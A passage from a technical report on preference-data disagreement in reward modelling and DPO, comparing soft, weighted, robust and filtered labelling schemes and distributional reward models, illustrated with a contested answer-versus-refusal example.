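Under the Bradley-Terry model, every close vote reflects a small difference in quality that raters perceive with some noise. That fits the two refusals but not the second pair, where each rater may see a large difference. The stored votes and ties can show which case applies, but a single margin can't. This is one reason Fang and colleagues' own method also predicts a spread for each reward.

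The same assumption can cause miscalibration even when every soft label is exact. Suppose Response C also refuses the pet question but gives better training advice than B, so 90% of raters prefer C to B. The 60% who want an answer still prefer A to both. Minimizing the soft-label loss over the three comparisons, with equal numbers of labels for each, gives rewards of about 1.03 for A, 0 for B and 1.17 for C.

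| Comparison | Share of raters | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 74% |
| C over B | 90% | 76% |
| A over C | 60% | 46% |

The reward model mispredicts all three vote shares and gives C the highest reward, although most raters prefer A. Larger panels wouldn't fix this, because no single set of rewards can reproduce these three shares.

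## Weighting the loss by disagreement

On the pet question, a soft label trains the model toward a 60% probability that A is preferred. A developer who wants to keep A, the majority's choice, as the outright winner can instead give the pair less weight in the loss than a pair on which everyone agreed.

### Weights, geometric averages and offsets

The simplest version multiplies the pair's loss by |2p − 1|, where p is the panel's share for A. This weight is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a 3–2 vote and 0 for an even split, which amounts to leaving the pair out. Let h be the reward margin in favor of A, either from a reward model or implied by a DPO policy. When A has the majority, the loss is:

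Weighted loss = −|2p − 1| × log sigmoid(h)

Geometric-averaged DPO puts the same factor inside the sigmoid:

Geometric-averaged loss = −log sigmoid((2p − 1) × h)

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* derives this by replacing each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both. The winner's probability becomes π(A)^p × π(B)^(1 − p), and the loser's has the exponents swapped. The ratio of the two averages is (π(A)/π(B))^(2p − 1), so the log-ratio is multiplied by 2p − 1. With an even split, the averages are identical and the pair has no effect.

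A third method requires the winner to lead by a set amount, c:

Offset loss = −log sigmoid(h − c)

Papers usually call c a margin, but "offset" avoids confusion with the reward margin. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sets c to |2p − 1|, so it grows with agreement. An evenly split pair has an offset of 0 and keeps the full ordinary hard-label loss. The offset increases the influence of agreed pairs, so contested pairs have less influence only by comparison.

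### How hard each loss pushes

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes h upward on a 60/40 pair. The values are the slopes from the previous section with the sign reversed, and DPO multiplies all of them by beta.

| Reward margin | Hard label | Soft label | Weighted hard label | Geometric average | Offset of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
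| 2.20 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 5.00 | 0.007 | −0.39 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.008 |

The soft label, the weighted label and the geometric average all start with a push of 0.1, a fifth of the hard label's. The soft label's push falls to zero at a margin of 0.41, while the other two continue past that point. The weighted label's push is always a fifth of the hard label's. The geometric average's push fades more slowly because only a fifth of the margin reaches the sigmoid, and above a margin of about 2.5 it exceeds the hard label's.

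### When conflicting votes stop training

On a single pair with A as the winner, only the soft label eventually stops pushing toward A. But a dataset may contain many pairs like the pet question, each labeled by its own five-person panel. About 32% of those panels will favor B, and the pushes from their labels will eventually balance the pushes toward A.

If all these pairs had the same weight, the weight would cancel out and the model would settle at 0.77, as it does with majority voting. But the weight depends on the vote, and panels that favor A are more often lopsided than panels that favor B. Averaged over all panels, the weight is 0.302 for A (0.078 × 1 + 0.259 × 0.6 + 0.346 × 0.2) and 0.102 for B. A therefore gets 75% of the total weight, although it wins only 68% of the panels.

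The table shows where each method settles, with the effect on the optimal policy at beta = 0.1.

| Treatment of each five-person vote | Predicted probability of A | Reward margin | Factor by which the odds of A over B rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| Majority label | 68% | 0.77 | 2,100 |
| Majority label with an offset | 73% | 1.00 | 22,000 |
| Weighted majority label | 75% | 1.08 | 50,000 |
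| Geometric average | 88% | 2.03 | 600 million |

Every method that keeps a winner becomes more overconfident than the plain majority vote if training runs long enough. Weighting reduces how much contested pairs affect the rest of the model, but not how confident the model becomes about those pairs. Larger panels make the overconfidence worse, as they do with majority voting.

A developer can reduce a pair's influence without making the model more confident by applying the weight to the soft-label loss and basing that weight on the average split among similar pairs rather than on each panel's own vote. The weight then cancels within that group, and the margin settles at 0.41.

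### Early tests with simulated raters

The soft labels in the 2024 experiments on geometric averaging came from PaLM 2-L, a Google model, rather than from human votes. The researchers calculated each label from the model's token probabilities, averaged over both orders of showing the two responses. Most of these labels were above 0.95 in existing datasets, so the researchers built new pairs that were harder to tell apart. They then trained a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, and had PaLM 2-L compare the smaller model's responses with its own. The table shows how often the trained model won.

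| Training data | DPO with hard labels | DPO with soft labels | Geometric-averaged DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, labels below 0.8 only | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Geometric averaging beat hard labels by two or three points throughout. However, the same model wrote the labels, the reference responses and the verdicts, and a policy can raise its win rate by reliably giving the response the judge prefers, so win rate does not measure calibration. On average, soft-label DPO most accurately predicted which of two responses the judge would prefer. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on familiar kinds of pairs to 61.6% on pairs that included GPT-4's responses.

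Geometric averaging worked best with a beta of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for ordinary DPO. With beta included, the gradient at the start of training is scaled by 0.15 for a unanimous pair and 0.03 for a 60/40 pair. Ordinary DPO scales both by 0.05. Part of the gain may therefore come from weighting clear pairs more heavily than ordinary DPO does.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the offset on a small reward model. They used the original human label to pick the winner and set the offset from ten verdicts by Llama-3 70B. For 150 test pairs, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and the average error fell from 26 to 23 percentage points. On prompts with one correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80.

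This design avoids most of the overconfidence in the table above because one person, rather than a majority, picks each winner. With single votes and a constant offset of 0.2, the margin on the pet question would settle at about 0.45. But 150 pairs is a small test, and three people guessed the "true" splits.

### Weights from real panels

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the individual human votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The method estimates each rater's reliability much as Dawid and Skene did, gives each pair its most probable label, and drops the ties. On MultiPref, it labeled 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting.

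Each remaining pair gets a weight based on the entropy of its votes, H, after giving more reliable raters more influence and ignoring ties:

weight = ½ × (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1)

H is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With equally reliable raters and λ = 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a 3–2 pair 0.51 and an evenly split pair 0.50. Contested pairs keep more than half the influence of unanimous ones, whereas weighting by |2p − 1| would give a 3–2 pair a fifth of a unanimous pair's influence. Using 1 − H directly as the weight would give the 3–2 pair only 0.03. Weighting by 1 − H did no better than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with GPT-4's.

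For Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref, the full method raised the length-adjusted win rate on this benchmark from 35.6% to 38.3%. Weighting alone raised it to 35.8%, and changing winners and dropping ties without weighting raised it to 37.5%. On Arena-Hard, which has harder requests, weighting alone lowered the win rate from 43.7% to 42.5%, while the full method raised it to 46.6%. Most of the benefit came from changing which pairs and winners the policy trained on. As with Dawid and Skene's method, a low reliability estimate can also reflect a consistent minority reading rather than carelessness.

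### Using the strength of each preference

Some datasets record how strongly each rater prefers a response, which lets the offset reflect strength instead of agreement. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, combined such an offset with a learned scale, q, for each prompt:

loss = −log sigmoid((h − c) / q)

Here c rises with the rated strength, and q lies between 0.5 and 2. A large q weakens the initial push and makes it fade more slowly, much as a small 2p − 1 does in geometric averaging.

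Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer3 and compared its responses with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, using a reward model as the judge. The offset alone won 54.8% of comparisons, and adding the learned scale raised this to 55.8%. The scale helped much more when they also divided each response's log-probability ratio by its length, raising the win rate from 56.6% to 65.3%. They warn that q may reflect errors in the auxiliary models used to fit it as well as real uncertainty, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a measure of how much raters disagree.

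Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, set the offset from the difference between the two responses' ratings:

loss = −log sigmoid(h − k × rating gap)

The gap is the winner's rating minus the loser's, and k controls how much the ratings count. In the earlier grades for the pet question, A wins 3–2, but its mean grade is one point lower than B's. If one grade point equals one unit of reward and k = 1, the initial push toward A falls from 0.50 to 0.27.

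Another version keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds (rating gap − h)² / (2V), where h is the margin and V is the assumed variance of the rating gaps. At V = 0.01, the value Viano and colleagues used, the pet question's margin would settle at about −0.99, and training would favor B even though the vote favored A.

In Viano and colleagues' experiments with AI-generated ratings, the first version performed best in three of six comparisons. To test its robustness, they swapped the winner's and loser's ratings in up to 30% of pairs. Performance fell quickly when k was large but hardly changed when k was moderate.

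### Losses that treat the minority as mistaken

Conservative DPO and robust DPO assume that every pair has a correct label and that a fraction ε of the labels were flipped by accident. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare the two. For a pair labeled as a win for A:

Conservative loss = −(1 − ε) log sigmoid(h) − ε log sigmoid(−h)

Robust loss = [−(1 − ε) log sigmoid(h) + ε log sigmoid(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

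The conservative loss has the same form as the soft-label loss, but uses one ε for the whole dataset. With ε = 0.1, every pair gets a soft label of 0.9, whether it concerns the haiku rule or the pet question. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) compared fixed rates with soft labels computed for each pair from the strength of agreement. On MultiPref, the AUROC for telling contested pairs from agreed ones was 0.81 with the FGD-Align method and 0.55 with fixed rates of 0.1 or 0.2. The method also weighs several criteria and the strength of each preference, so computing a label for each pair may not explain the whole difference.

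The second term has a minus sign in the conservative loss and a plus sign in the robust loss. Conservative DPO therefore subtracts ε from the hard label's push, while robust DPO adds ε / (1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.4 and a margin of zero, the push is 0.1 under conservative DPO and 2.5 under robust DPO.

Now suppose that each pair like the pet question has a label from one random rater, and that the developer treats the 40% who choose B as mistaken. Under robust DPO, the average push at a margin of zero is:

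0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.5

This equals the push from a hard label for A when nobody disagrees. The two are equal at every other margin too, so training never reaches a stopping point. More generally, the predicted probability of A settles at p(1 − 2ε) + ε under conservative DPO and at (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε) under robust DPO.

| Assumed flip rate, ε | Conservative DPO predicts A | Robust DPO predicts A |
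|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 100% |

Robust DPO reconstructs what the labels would have been without the assumed errors. When the dissent is sincere, this removes the minority's view and trains the model as if the majority's verdict were unanimous. Conservative DPO understates the majority's preference in this case, because the individual votes already reflect the disagreement and the loss softens them again.

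The correction works well when the dissenting labels are wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive movie reviews after randomly flipping 40% of the labels, so every dissenting label was an error. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. Robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO on the clean labels, while DPO on the flipped labels averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83.

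More recent methods estimate errors separately for each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) predicts the chance of a flip from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model and their reward margin. A pair with an estimated chance of 0.5 has no effect, and a higher estimate makes the loss favor the response the rater rejected. Xu and colleagues attribute flips to outside causes such as distraction or tampering. If their model estimated a flip rate of 0.4 for the pet question, its target would also be 100%.

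*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every label full weight at first and reduces the weight if the policy strongly contradicts the label. A weight of zero reverses the label, so a policy that strongly prefers A could turn sincere votes for B into votes for A. In the paper's language-model experiments with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the win rate did not fall as more labels were flipped, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO on clean labels.

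But they also prove a limit on what any such method can detect from one label per pair. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely in advance, even a test given the true reward margin, d, will misclassify a label with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). On the pet question, where d is 0.41, the test is wrong 40% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Asking the same raters again, or reading the reasons they gave, would be better evidence of whether a vote for B was a mistake.

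## Leaving contested items out

Many developers delete contested pairs before training, which has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. They reason that if raters can't agree on a winner, the label may be wrong, and the model will learn more from cleaner data. A strict filter removes most pairs like the pet question, but the few that remain look far more settled than they are, and the reward model loses its examples of conflicting provisions.

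### Rules for dropping items

The strictest rule keeps a pair only if every rater chose the same response. *Whose Gold?* (2026) applied a version of this rule to MultiPref, where two pools each supply two of the four raters. Requiring agreement within each pool left 27.6% of the pairs, and the two experts alone disagreed on 50.1%. A looser rule sets a minimum majority. With five raters, a developer might keep pairs with 5–0 or 4–1 votes and drop those with 3–2 votes. For grades, a developer can set a maximum range and remove items whose highest and lowest grades are further apart.

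Some filters select pairs by how strong the preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. When they had called one response "slightly better", they chose the same response again only 58.6% of the time (17 of 29 comparisons). The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better".

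A filter can also run during reinforcement learning. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two AI judges score each response, and the method measures their disagreement as:

d = (highest score − lowest score) / (number of points on the scale − 1)

Scores of 6 and 2 on a 7-point scale give d = 0.67. If d exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the responses in its group that stayed within the threshold. Under GRPO, a response with an average reward is neither reinforced nor discouraged.

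### HelpSteer2 and its successors

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at NVIDIA filtered a well-known preference dataset. Three raters scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. If their scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it. The team kept the three scores closest to each other and removed the sample if even those differed by more than two points. This last step removed about 10% of samples. Together with other checks, such as excluding raters who often disagreed with the rest, the filtering removed about half of all annotations. The team chose two points as a compromise because some differences reflect personal preference rather than misunderstanding.

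For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters compared two responses directly on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team averaged the three closest votes and rounded the result. It dropped 10% of the pairs because those three votes were more than two points apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Some of that rise is an automatic result of deleting the votes that disagree most.

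Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the same rules on a larger scale in the successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They explain that a wide spread suggests the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. They include pairs with an average of zero in the public dataset, but don't train reward models on them. They also remove tasks with potentially unsafe prompts or responses, so a reward model trained on this data learns little directly about requests like the pet question.

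Keeping the three closest votes can hide a disagreement that the spread limit is meant to catch. On the pet question, raters 1 to 3 gave A one point more than B, and raters 4 and 5 gave B four points more than A. On the NVIDIA scale, their votes might be −1, −1, −1, 3 and 3. The three closest votes are all −1, so the pair would pass with perfect agreement that A is slightly better. If the developer instead dropped every "slightly better" vote, only raters 4 and 5 would remain, and B would win unanimously.

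### What survives the filter

Even without deleting individual votes, a filter changes the apparent split. Under a unanimity rule, the probability that a pair survives a random panel of m raters is:

p^m + (1 − p)^m

With five raters and p = 0.6, the probability that all five agree is 0.078 + 0.010, or about 9%. Among the items kept, the odds that the label favors A are (p / (1 − p))^m, so the margin that matches these labels is m times the margin that matches the raters, or 2.03 instead of 0.41 in this example.

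| Rule with five raters | 60/40 pairs kept | Kept pairs that favor A | Learned margin | Factor by which the odds of A over B rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no filter | 100% | 68% | 0.77 | 2,100 |
| At least four votes for one side | 42% | 79% | 1.35 | 760,000 |
| Unanimity | 9% | 88% | 2.03 | 600 million |

The last column again assumes beta = 0.1. Larger panels make the effect stronger. With nine raters, a unanimity rule keeps only about 1% of these pairs, and the raters prefer A in 97% of those.

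Soft labels don't correct this. Under the four-vote rule, the average soft label for the surviving pairs is 0.71 instead of 0.6.

The filter also greatly reduces the share of contested pairs in the data. If a dataset is half 60/40 pairs and half 99/1 pairs, the 60/40 pairs make up only 8% of what remains after a unanimity filter. The model may then see too few of them to reach a margin of 2.03, and its scores will depend more on what it learned from the clear cases. If the same five people label everything and always split 3–2 on this kind of request, none of these pairs pass the filter.

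### Extrapolating from the clear cases

Suppose we could place requests on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 1. Raters agree that the model should answer requests below 0.2 and decline those above 0.8, and the filter removes most of those in between. A reward model that switches to favoring refusals at 0.3 fits the remaining data as well as one that switches at 0.7. If the pet question is at 0.5, these two models favor opposite responses, and the filtered data doesn't show which is right. The reward model's preference may then depend on incidental features, such as response length or how often refusals are the preferred response elsewhere in the data.

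Raters tend to disagree most at the boundaries between categories. In the hate-speech data that Muhumuza and colleagues studied, disagreement was concentrated between "hate speech" and "offensive", so keeping only unanimously labeled posts would remove many of those that show where raters draw the line. Pruning conflicting criteria had a similar effect on CoVal's rubrics.

The evidence on which way borderline requests will move is indirect. Zhang and colleagues looked at MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and one response complied while the other refused. An AI judge chose the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%, and called the rest ties. They also examined the 50 prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, that their model predicted would be most divisive. Twenty-one involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred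 complying every time. These results show that a model can lean heavily to one side on requests that divide people, although the judges weren't reward models trained on filtered data.

Filtering raters can have the opposite effect. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, the remaining harm ratings were higher, which would favor refusals. They warn that excluding annotations or items this way may discard valid signal along with noise.

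The direction probably depends on which clear cases remain. A general helpfulness dataset with the unsafe requests removed mostly teaches that a fuller answer is better, so I would expect—

though this is only a guess—a reward model trained on it to lean toward answering. A safety dataset whose clear cases are mostly dangerous requests could have the opposite effect.

### Whether filtering improves the model

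Wang and colleagues tested their filter on HelpSteer2-Preference. Their reward model scored 93.7% on RewardBench with the filter and 92.7% when they restored the pairs with a wide spread. When they restored those pairs and also used every vote instead of the closest three, the score fell to 92.3%. They also used RewardBench to choose between versions of each model, so a one-point gap is modest evidence. Restoring the pairs with a wide spread barely changed the safety score, which compares refusing with complying on unsafe requests (94.2% against 94.3%). RewardBench has one correct winner for every pair, so its scores don't measure the filter's effect on contested requests.

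The most direct test of filtering by rater agreement is *RA-DPO*, by Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026). They used social media posts that six people had each labeled as sexist or not, and trained GPT-4o with DPO to prefer the majority's label over the opposite one.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0 | 0.724 |
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |
| Top 30%, ranked mainly by agreement | 1,661 | 0.821 |
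| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| Only 3–3 votes | 665 | 0.653 |

The top 30% did as well as the full dataset, but random subsets did about as well as filtered ones of the same size. The task didn't need all the data. Training only on 3–3 votes unsurprisingly made the model worse, since the winner of a tied vote is arbitrary.

Dropping difficult pairs produces larger gains. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split their data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on the other half. After three rounds with different splits, they trained a new policy on the 50% of pairs with the lowest average loss. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B.

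"Difficult" doesn't mean contested here. The main dataset, UltraFeedback, has no rater split to measure because its ratings come from GPT-4 instead of a human panel. In a second dataset, examples near the point where training began to do harm included long arithmetic and translation from Japanese to Filipino. Some of the hardest examples seemed to have the wrong label, but reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help. Larger models could also use more of the difficult pairs. The best share to keep rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model, whereas a rater split doesn't depend on model size.

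Reward margins also predict disagreement poorly. When Zhang and colleagues used small margins to identify contested MultiPref pairs, four standard reward models had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

Filtering by loss can still distort a contested item. Suppose each pair like the pet question has a label from one random rater, and the model already predicts 60% for A. The loss is 0.51 if the rater chose A and 0.92 if the rater chose B. A cutoff between these values keeps every label for A and deletes every label for B, so a 60/40 split becomes unanimous.

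Other selection studies disagree about which pairs are useful. *Less is More* (2025) treats margins near zero as a sign of ambiguous labels, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps pairs with small margins. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) looks for pairs with a large target margin that the current policy hasn't learned. *Less is More* also found almost no correlation between margins from a separate reward model and those implied by a DPO policy, so a pair can look ambiguous by one measure and clear by the other.

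In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) selected training examples by agreement between AI judges. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. The method kept a response as a good example if every score was at least 7, or as a bad example if every score was at most 4, provided that the variance of the scores was below 2.5. Only 3.45% of responses passed. Training on this set raised Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4o, from 7.41 to 7.50. The score was 7.24 after training on a set filtered without the variance limit and 7.10 after training on a random set of the same size.

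Each judge graded a different quality, so this filter removes responses that satisfy one criterion and fail another, much as a developer might remove responses on which two provisions conflict. The variance limit reportedly cut the dataset from about 4,297 examples to 1,871, which is also hard to explain. Scores that pass either threshold are within three points of each other, so their variance can exceed 2.5 only in extreme cases such as 7, 7 and 10.

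Both studies found losses in mathematics. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the MT-Bench math score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, possibly because the filter removed many of the few math prompts, although ordinary DPO lowered it further. Gao and colleagues' Mistral policy scored 14.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 30.4% for ordinary DPO. They attribute the low score partly to the missing difficult examples and partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

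### What to do with the removed items

Relabeling makes sense when the disagreement may come from mistakes. The developer can add raters, as HelpSteer2 did, or ask the original raters to discuss their ratings. In *EditScore* (2025), a project on judging edited images, discussion between pairs of annotators raised full agreement by 12.12% on one of the qualities judged. Discussion can correct a misreading, but on the pet question it might only show which rater gives way first. If the recorded reasons show that raters applied different provisions, the specification's writers can decide which one governs before anyone relabels the pair.

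AI models can relabel pairs too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. When a single older reward model chose which labels to reverse, people agreed with only 57% of the reversals, so accurate relabeling depends heavily on the quality of the reward model.

Developers can also keep the removed pairs as ties, with a soft label of 0.5. If unanimous five-person votes count as wins and all other votes count as ties, the average label for 60/40 pairs is 0.53. The optimal policy's odds of A over B then rise about fourfold, compared with 58-fold under ordinary soft labels. However, the labels are underconfident on clearer pairs, since a 90/10 split gets an average label of only 0.80. A developer who has the vote counts can avoid both errors by using the vote shares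 as labels.

Contested items are also useful for testing. *PLC-DPO* (2026) kept all 10,461 MultiPref pairs out of training and divided them into unanimous pairs, pairs with a dissenting minority, and pairs where a tie was the most common answer. Many benchmarks leave such items out. *Omni-Reward* (2025), for example, discarded 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general capability benchmarks, since a judge that always picks a winner penalizes models for following a consistent refusal policy. A developer can do this and still keep the prompts in a separate test set.

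That test set needs new votes. A pair with a true 80/20 split produces a 3–2 result in either direction about 26% of the time, so some items that looked contested from the first panel's votes will turn out to have a clear majority.

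## Predicting a spread as well as a mean reward

A developer can filter or relabel a contested pair only after a panel has labeled it. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses that no rater has seen, and an ordinary reward model gives each one a single number. A distributional reward model instead predicts a range of rewards for each response. If it works, the developer can see whether a middling reward means that raters all find the response mediocre or that some like it and others think it breaks the rules.

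### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced this approach in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They start from hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. If the developer pools everyone's votes, the rater's identity and the provision the rater had in mind are both hidden context.

Their example is an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Trained on the pooled votes, the assistant leaves the grants out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

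They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such votes ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This explains the three-response example in the section on soft labels, where most raters preferred A to both refusals but C got the highest reward. A beats each refusal 60% of the time, while C beats B 90% of the time and A 40%, for an average of 65%.

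Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same three shares in a proof. In their version, 60% of raters value the response in A's place at 10 and the rest value it at 0, so its mean value is 6. The reward model instead ranks the response in C's place first, although its mean value is 2.8.

Unlimited comparisons wouldn't solve this, because a vote records which option a rater prefers, not how strongly. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, and B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. The vote is 50/50, but B is better on average. If B is instead worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the other half, the vote is still 50/50, but B is worse on average.

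### The mean-and-variance model

The simplest distributional model gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats raters' rewards as draws from a normal distribution. The probability that a rater prefers A is then:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The developer trains the model by minimizing −log P(winner beats loser), as with Bradley-Terry. The spread is supposed to represent differences between raters rather than uncertainty from limited data, so it shouldn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

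Two pairs can have the same win rate for different reasons. The first pair below consists of two refusals of the pet question that differ slightly in wording. The second is the original pair, where Response A answers and Response B declines. The numbers are invented.

| | Close call | Polarizing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rewards | 0.1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Standard deviation of each reward | 0.28 | 2.8 |
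| Difference in means / combined spread | 0.1 / 0.396 | 1 / 3.96 |
| Share preferring the first response | 60% | 60% |

A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a margin of 0.41.

The extra parameter also helps with the three-response example. Let A have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, while B and C have means of 0 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.055. The model predicts that 60% of raters prefer A to B, 90% prefer C to B and 59% prefer A to C. These predictions are within about a point of the true shares, while the best Bradley-Terry fit misses each share by about 14 points.

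### Why votes can't fix the scale

The polarizing pair in the table is the close call with its means and standard deviations multiplied by ten. The win rate stays the same because the factor of ten cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every win rate unchanged, and so does adding a constant to all the means.

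Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the unknown factor could even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted vote. Votes alone therefore can't show that raters are deeply divided over the pet question but hardly care how a refusal is worded. Any such difference in the model's output comes from how the network happens to generalize.

More responses per prompt would help show which responses have the widest spreads relative to the others. With three responses, there are three win rates and four unknowns after we fix the zero point and the scale. With four responses, there are six win rates and six unknowns. But many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and even with four, the scale for each prompt remains arbitrary.

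Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method with a ratio, which a common factor doesn't affect:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

A low r² means that hidden context accounts for much of the variation in rewards. The model was Llama-2-7B, trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts revealed which standard applied, so GPT-3.5 relabeled a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The model therefore detected the conflict between the two standards, even though nothing in the data marked it.

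However, its mean rewards were no safer than an ordinary reward model's. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, the ordinary model trained on the mixture gave the harmful response the higher reward 25.1% of the time. Using the mean alone, the mean-and-variance model did so 30.5% of the time. It did better than the ordinary model only when the researchers also penalized the spread.

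### What ties and grades add

If raters can report ties and say how strongly they prefer a response, the developer can attach fixed distances to those labels. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. With these cutoffs, the two pairs in the earlier table produce very different labels:

| Rater's label | Close call | Polarizing pair |
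|---|---|---|
| First response significantly better | Under 0.1% | 45% |
| First response slightly better | 16% | 10% |
| Tie | 78% | 10% |
| Second response slightly better | 6% | 9% |
| Second response significantly better | Under 0.1% | 26% |

Training minimizes the KL divergence between these predicted shares and the raters' actual labels. Multiplying everything by ten would now change the predictions. The cutoffs are still a choice, and using them requires assuming that "significantly better" means the same distance for every rater and prompt.

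Zhang and colleagues also allow the two rewards to be correlated, since a rater who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. They replace the combined variance with σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1. This ρ can't be negative, but it probably should be on the pet question, because raters who like an answer tend to dislike a refusal.

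Their other model is a classifier over rating levels. It is trained on raters' actual scores to predict, for each response, the share of raters who would give each score from 1 to 5. It doesn't need a normal distribution, and its units come from the rating scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues' categorical model looks similar, with ten levels, but it is trained only on comparisons. Its loss depends on which of two levels is higher, not on how far apart they are.

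If p_i and q_j are the shares of raters who give A score i and B score j, we can estimate the vote by treating the two scores as independent:

P(A beats B) = Σ_{i > j} p_i q_j + ½ Σ_i p_i q_i

Independence can be a poor assumption. In the running example, the five raters gave A grades of 6, 6, 5, 2 and 3 on a seven-point scale, and gave B grades of 5, 5, 4, 6 and 7. The formula gives A a 36% chance of winning, and fitting a normal distribution to each set of grades gives 32%. The actual vote was 3–2 for A. Both estimates ignore which grades came from the same rater, such as the 2 for A and the 6 for B. A developer who needs the vote share as well as the spread should therefore train on both kinds of label.

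### Whether the models detect contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of these models. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using the individual annotations described in the first section, and tested each model on 500 held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on. The ordinary reward models learned either from combined labels, such as majority votes, or from every rater's label as a separate example. On HelpSteer2, they also trained regression models to predict the 1-to-5 scores directly.

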